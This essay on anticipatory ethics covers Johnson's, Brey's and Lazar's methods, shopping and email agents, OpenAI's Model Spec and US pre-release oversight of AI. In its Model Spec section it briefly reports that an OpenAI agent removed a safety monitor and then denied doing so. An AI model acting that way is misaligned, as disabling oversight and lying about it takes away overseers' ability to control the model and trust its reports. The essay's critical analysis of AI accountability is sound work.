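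To identify the issues, the ethicist compares each description with a checklist of harms, rights, justice and well-being. The values have to be specific enough to check. Brey describes information privacy as the right to control access to information about oneself, so the ethicist can ask whether a planned system would give people that control. Because any checklist is incomplete, he also recommends consulting the ethics literature and the views of the people affected. The ethicist then evaluates how serious and likely each issue is, and where values conflict. The results can then be used to guide the design, assign responsibilities or advise governments.

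### An agent that shops

Brey (2012), in *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT*, applies the method to ambient intelligence, electronic surroundings that sense people and respond to them. One device he mentions is a refrigerator that checks its contents and buys food on its own. Neither he nor Johnson analyzes a purchasing agent at all three levels, but doing so makes it easier to see what the procedure adds to her account.

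At the technology level, the ethicist considers software agents in general. This technology inherently allows someone to become bound by an act they never approved. Nearly every version will also need information about its user's wishes, which raises privacy concerns before anyone has designed a product. The ethicist can also ask at this level whether the technology should exist at all, as people asked about nuclear technology because of the bomb. Johnson feared that ethicists would never reach this question of worth, and the technology level gives them a definite point at which to ask it.

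The artifact is a program with a payment card and a record of what the household eats. That record could reveal an illness or a religion, whoever the customer is. A supermarket might also pay the manufacturer to have the agent favour its products. The customer may never notice, since the agent is meant to save them from comparing prices.

Suppose next that a care home installs the agent for a resident with dementia. Brey notes that a device may ask its users for informed consent, but some users, including young children and adults without mental capacity, cannot give it. A confirmation button that protects most customers would not protect this resident. Her daughter may be paying the bill, and the care home may want the agent to restrict what she eats. Other people have interests too, such as a resident with an allergy who shares the refrigerator.

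The ethicist now has to define autonomy specifically enough to check. It could mean that the resident, or someone entitled to act for her, can see an order before payment, understand it and cancel it. In the evaluation, this requirement conflicts with convenience, because an agent that asks about every pint of milk is of little use. A spending limit with a delay before unusual purchases might be a reasonable compromise. The ethicist can then propose duties for the manufacturer, the retailer, the care home and the daughter.

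An ethicist using Johnson's account would have reached several of these points. She already treats the care home's staff and rules as part of the system, and Johnson and Noorman want developers to address responsibility early. The procedure makes the ethicist less likely to consider only the ordinary customer, and it produces requirements that an engineer can test, but it cannot make the manufacturer adopt them. Brey also treats assigning responsibility as only an optional later stage, whereas for Johnson it is a reason to begin.

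### What forecasting costs

The method is most informative at the application level, but it is also most likely to be wrong there, because each added detail about the user, the setting or the purpose is another guess. If an analysis depends on three guesses, and each has a 70 percent chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all three are right is only about 34 percent. Brey accepts that forecasts will always overlook many likely devices and uses, and that some of the predicted ones will never appear because of engineering problems, low demand or a lack of public acceptance.

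A thorough forecast also takes a lot of time and resources. Brey wants to consult engineers, forecasters, historians, sociologists and marketing experts, and to consider how the technology might combine with others in fields from health care to defence. Even the ETICA researchers lacked the resources to carry out all the studies they would have liked. Developers continue to make decisions during this work, so it may be too late for ethicists to use what they learn. Brey also says that ethicists have a particular interest in futures that involve harm or injustice. Nordmann's warning applies here too, because after months spent on one such future, ethicists may find it hard to remember that it is hypothetical.

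Brey (2017) acknowledges that those who study established technologies can make better-informed judgments because they have data on real products and their effects, while those who study emerging technologies have only speculative data. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and a checklist cannot remove it. Ethicists can still use their effort well by settling the generic issues first and forecasting in detail only where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

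The shopping refrigerator suggests why that order makes sense. It was a forecast in 2012, and people can now subscribe to general software agents that shop for them through their existing accounts. An ethicist who had concentrated on kitchen sensors would have prepared for the wrong device, but the questions about unapproved purchases, private records and users who cannot consent would have applied to these agents with little change.

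## What would Johnson's method ask of AI developers and governments before release?

In an April 2025 essay, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, takes the term "anticipatory ethics" from Johnson's 2011 chapter on software agents. He thinks that merely reacting to digital technologies has proved inadequate, and that people need to start earlier with AI. His main example is language-model agents, which use a large language model to decide what to do next and can carry out long tasks without a person supervising each step.

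Lazar says looking ahead is most useful when the technology is improving quickly, discoveries could reach the whole of society soon after researchers make them, the best and worst outcomes are far apart, and people can influence the outcome beforehand. He admits that the second condition is contentious, because technologies often take years to become useful products. But a company can deliver a new AI model to billions of people as a software update.

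On the fourth condition, he contrasts AI with nanotechnology, cloning and medicine, where he thinks ethicists can do little more than advise on whether the work should go ahead. The makers of an AI agent can adjust how it behaves. Johnson would probably find this contrast overstated, since she thought people could also influence the rules and practices around nanotechnology.

### The technological horizon

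Lazar wants ethicists to stay generally within what he calls the technological horizon, the range of possible futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know now about AI systems and present society. An ethicist who imagines a purely hypothetical machine has few facts to argue from and no way to influence its design, and if they also let politics, markets and customs vary, they have to invent the society around the machine too.

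Within the horizon, Lazar asks which features would make harm or benefit more likely if developers extended today's systems in some plausible way and released them into today's institutions. He calls these features hazards and opportunities. For example, large platform companies already have considerable power over their users, so he expects capable agents would tend to concentrate that power further. He doesn't predict that this will happen, since other forces may counteract this tendency. An engineer can still use the warning, perhaps by letting customers take an agent's memory of them to a rival company.

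Conditional claims require less forecasting than Brey's detailed scenarios, because they can be right even if nobody ever builds the system. But today's AI has too many plausible extensions for anyone to study them all, so choosing which to study still requires a rough sense of which are likely.

Lazar's main evidence that such work is effective comes from discriminatory machine learning, in which software trained on data treats some groups worse than others. He argues that it has done less severe harm so far than a reader of the research might have feared, and he gives the researchers much of the credit. They showed that careless use would produce predictable biases, proposed ways to reduce them, and argued against using systems that nobody could repair. His examples are Google's racist labelling of photographs, early search results for "black girls", and face-recognition software that was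 less accurate for some groups. In each case, he says, people found the fault early, which led to improvements in the system.

Lazar's examples support a weaker claim than the one he makes. All three concern products already in use, so the critics corrected the technology early but did not shape it before release. He partly concedes this when he says that researchers intervened beforehand "or at least early". He also doesn't compare similar systems whose developers did and did not receive warnings, so he can't rule out other explanations. The harm may have stayed low because organisations adopted the software slowly, or it may only look low because people who never learn that a program rejected them can't complain. The warnings still plausibly helped, since a published test of a company's product gives that company a reason to fix it.

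### Hype, present harms and transformative AI

Some critics say that anticipatory ethics feeds hype, because an ethicist who discusses what powerful AI might do has to agree in part with the companies selling it. Lazar replies that conditional claims can't plausibly contribute to hype. That defends the ethicist's argument, but not how other people use it. Readers drop the "if", as Nordmann complained about nanotechnology, and a company's marketing department can do the same.

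Critics also say that talk of future risks distracts from present harms. Lazar answers that work on one problem may help or hinder work on another, and that only evidence can show which. That seems right, but then the evidence might contradict his verdict that the complaint is wrong "on every level". He is more convincing when he says that future harms could be morally more serious than present ones, and that people can't find out whether they are without studying them.

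The objection closest to Johnson's concerns is the charge of technological determinism. Lazar agrees that some predictions deserve it, such as the argument that superintelligent AI would end human life whatever kind of society it entered, and the early fear that synthetic content would destroy democratic institutions by itself. In his own method, he looks for features that make an outcome more or less likely, and then for points where people can intervene. He cites Johnson here, and the method does apply her premise of contingency.

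Lazar suspects that the method can cover transformative AI, though he leaves the question open. By transformative AI he means AI that rapidly changes nearly every sector of society and has capabilities that are hard to anticipate in detail. Such systems will probably have similar architectures to current ones and come from the same companies, and society will probably look much as it does now when they arrive. He would like ethicists to prepare something like standard operating procedures that people could adapt at short notice.

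Holding institutions fixed is reasonable for the moment a technology arrives but less so for the years afterwards, because a technology that changes every sector also changes those institutions. To address this, Lazar suggests tracing the steps from present society to a new one, which he thinks is easier to justify than simply imagining the result. His more cautious option is to criticise the goals that AI companies announce. If a company says it is building safe superintelligence but has not considered how the public would control it, Lazar thinks the company is already putting democracy at risk. An ethicist can make this criticism without knowing whether the company will succeed.

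### Can developers put values into an AI system?

In *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) argue that it is a mistake to describe the aim of ethical design as putting good values into a machine, as people often do. They define a value as something a person or group regards as important. Values are abstract, and people keep reinterpreting them. Respect for persons, for example, had no connection to medicine until the 1970s, when people extended it to require informed consent for experiments. Code is a different kind of thing from a value. A programmer can let 0 stand for "male" and 1 for "female", but the digits mean this only because people agree on it.

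Their best example comes from Lambrecht and Tucker, who studied how a social network distributed an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering. The advertisement was deliberately gender-neutral, yet fewer women than men saw it. The network auctioned each chance to show an advertisement, and companies selling products bid more to reach young women, so showing them the job advertisement cost more. The bias came from the code together with the advertisers' budgets and common ideas about women as shoppers, so an engineer who searched the code for a rule against women would not have found one.

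This is compatible with Johnson's earlier claim that values enter technology, because she has long used "technology" to mean the whole system, including the people in it, as in her and Miller's discussion of the low bridges on Long Island. The 2024 paper applies the same analysis to code and is stricter about the wording. Johnson and Verdicchio don't think that values are only in people's heads, since people attribute values to a device partly because of its features. An ethicist therefore still has a reason to care how engineers design it.

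Their case against the word "embedded" is weaker. They criticise the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who distinguishes the values designers embed in a system from the values the system realises in use. Suppose Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, embeds the value of defending Israeli lives, and Hamas finds a tactic that gets through it. Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether the value has become "disembedded", although nobody has changed the code. Van de Poel's distinction seems well suited to such cases, because he could answer that the value is still embedded but no longer realised, much as a smoke alarm with a flat battery is still a safety device.

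Johnson and Verdicchio don't mind engineers calling a line of code an instance of a value if it helps them work, but they object to telling the public this, because it suggests that better code will solve the problem. Whatever the code is called, improving it may not be enough. To get more women to see the job advertisement, the network might have to change the auction, which is a business decision.

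### Training a model on written principles

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values the guidance now follows: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI writes the document and trains its models to respect the boundaries in it. Johnson and Verdicchio wrote before this version appeared, so using their argument to assess it extends their work.

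Their objection to treating values as fixed things that engineers insert doesn't fit OpenAI's approach well, because OpenAI wants its models to interpret values in new situations. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to "understand human intentions and values" so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. A model trained this way can respond to the details of a case in a way that a digit standing for "male" can't.

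Someone still has to decide what the values mean. OpenAI interprets human agency as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A customer who buys an AI agent to avoid choosing groceries may define human agency differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases.

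One passage that Mowshowitz quotes does deal with a conflict, in which a user is about to send an angry email and may regret it. OpenAI wants the model to raise this possibility and help the user reflect, but not to treat its guess about the user's later opinion as a decision the user has already made. This balances care and agency sensibly. Whether it works as intended also depends on things outside the model, such as how often the warnings appear, whether the user can turn them off, and whether an employer is reading them. On Johnson and Verdicchio's account, these are all part of the AI system, and training the model won't settle them.

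The written principles are also poor evidence of what a model will do. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The Model Spec is more useful as a public commitment. Because OpenAI has said that its models should be honest, a regulator or customer can ask it to explain that denial. Such questions would make the Model Spec part of what Johnson and Noorman call responsibility practices, although it gives nobody the power to insist on an answer.

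### Shaping the design or checking the result

Recent American policy has focused on checking nearly finished models. In June 2026, the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Johnson's main papers on anticipatory ethics are years older than these measures, so the comparison that follows is not hers.

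Checking a finished model largely avoids the problem Collingridge identified, because inspectors can test a real system instead of imagining one. But by then the developer has already paid to train it. With a month left, inspectors can ask for extra safeguards, a limited release or a delay, but they can hardly ask for a different product.

Inspection can still influence design if developers know what to expect, as Johnson argued about liability, so the framework's secrecy matters. Conner reports that by mid-October the administration had not published it, and that it was unclear which models it covered and who had access to it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy has gone to court to enforce its request for information.

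Critics of the order disagree about its main fault. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it relies on broad executive discretion and is designed to bypass ordinary rule-making and accountability. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks it provides the basis for a workable system but should have made the framework mandatory. For an approach that aims to influence design, secrecy is the more serious problem. A developer might follow a published voluntary standard because it fears being sued later, but it can't design to a standard it hasn't seen. Officials have a good reason to keep some test questions secret, since a company could train its model to pass them, but that doesn't justify keeping secret which models the framework covers.

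The other new measure could begin earlier in development. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. The deadline is part of a "nonbinding accord", as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes it, quoting Semafor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until January to produce standards for their internal controls. The auditors may therefore start work before they have those standards to apply.

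An auditor on a continuing contract could examine a system while engineers are still changing it. But an auditor who sees only the final test results will face the same limits as the government does with its 30 days. Johnson and Noorman's recommendations suggest a wider task that includes asking who can stop a release, who keeps the records after an accident and who answers complaints.

### An agent that sends email

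In 2025, Lazar thought that language-model agents might stall for years because they were too unreliable for real work. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Each has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*).

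OpenAI announced Dots in September, less than a day after it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) notes that Dots ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra, so the delay didn't stop the launch. A decision about one model can leave open what people build with an older one, though this doesn't show that Dots were unsafe.

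In an imagined case, an illustrator asks her Dot to pay her bills. A fraudster posing as her printer emails new bank details. The Dot asks her to approve the payment and shows her the printer's name and the usual amount, but not the changed account number, so she approves it. A human has made the final decision, but without the one fact that mattered. The designers decided what she would see, and the approval step has made it easier to blame her without giving her much control.

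Johnson has not written about Dots, but her work with Noorman suggests several questions that a developer should settle before releasing such an agent. OpenAI may have settled some of them already.

| Matter | What the developer would decide during design | Basis in Johnson's work |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Which emails and payments count as sensitive, and what the user sees before agreeing | Say precisely what "autonomous" means |
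| Losses | When OpenAI, the maker of a connected app, the seller or the user has to pay, and where to complain | Keep the agent tied to the people who design and deploy it |
| Records | What the agent read and did, what the user approved, and which model handled the task | Address responsibility early |
| Other people | How the agent may use messages from people who never agreed to deal with it | Treat the agent as a sociotechnical system |
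| Workplaces | Who may connect an agent to a company account, and who trains the staff and checks its work | Establish responsibility practices |

The record of which model handled a task matters because OpenAI now sends different Dots tasks to different models to save computing power. If an agent keeps making the same mistake, investigators will need to know whether one model is causing it. The row on other people matters because a Dot can carry information between ChatGPT and the workplace services Slack and Teams. A colleague may have written a message for one reader without knowing that an agent will use it elsewhere.

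OpenAI spent about two months refining Dots with subscribers to its $100-a-month plan before releasing it to the wider public. This is a good way to find faults that nobody predicted. But the company describes these subscribers as eager early adopters, and they may notice errors that a less experienced user would miss. The group also didn't include people who receive an agent's emails without being customers. OpenAI also measures how well its agents perform tasks such as booking classes and ordering groceries, but a customer couldn't learn from a high score who should refund a mistaken order.

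### Ethicists on the payroll

Someone has to raise these matters while the engineers are still working, and an ethicist inside the company is well placed to do so. But Johnson's worry about co-optation in nanotechnology applies here too. The company controls access to unreleased systems, and because Meta sells a rival agent, it can treat every delay as helping a competitor. An ethicist who wants the illustrator to see the changed account number might settle for a general warning about fraud to keep being invited to meetings. Outside auditors face similar pressure if the company they examine can choose and replace them.

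Publishing the rules gives some protection, because people who don't depend on the company can check them. Mowshowitz compared the new Model Spec with the old one and found that OpenAI had moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects to a level that users can override. He regretted the change, though he also reported an AI model's assessment that it made no practical difference. As an outside writer, he could object freely in public, which an ethicist at OpenAI might have found awkward.

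OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". It has since asked the public where they disagree with the balance in the new version. But OpenAI still decides which objections to accept. An ethicist working there could ask for written reasons whenever the company rejects advice about a release, and for the right to show those reasons to the outside auditor.
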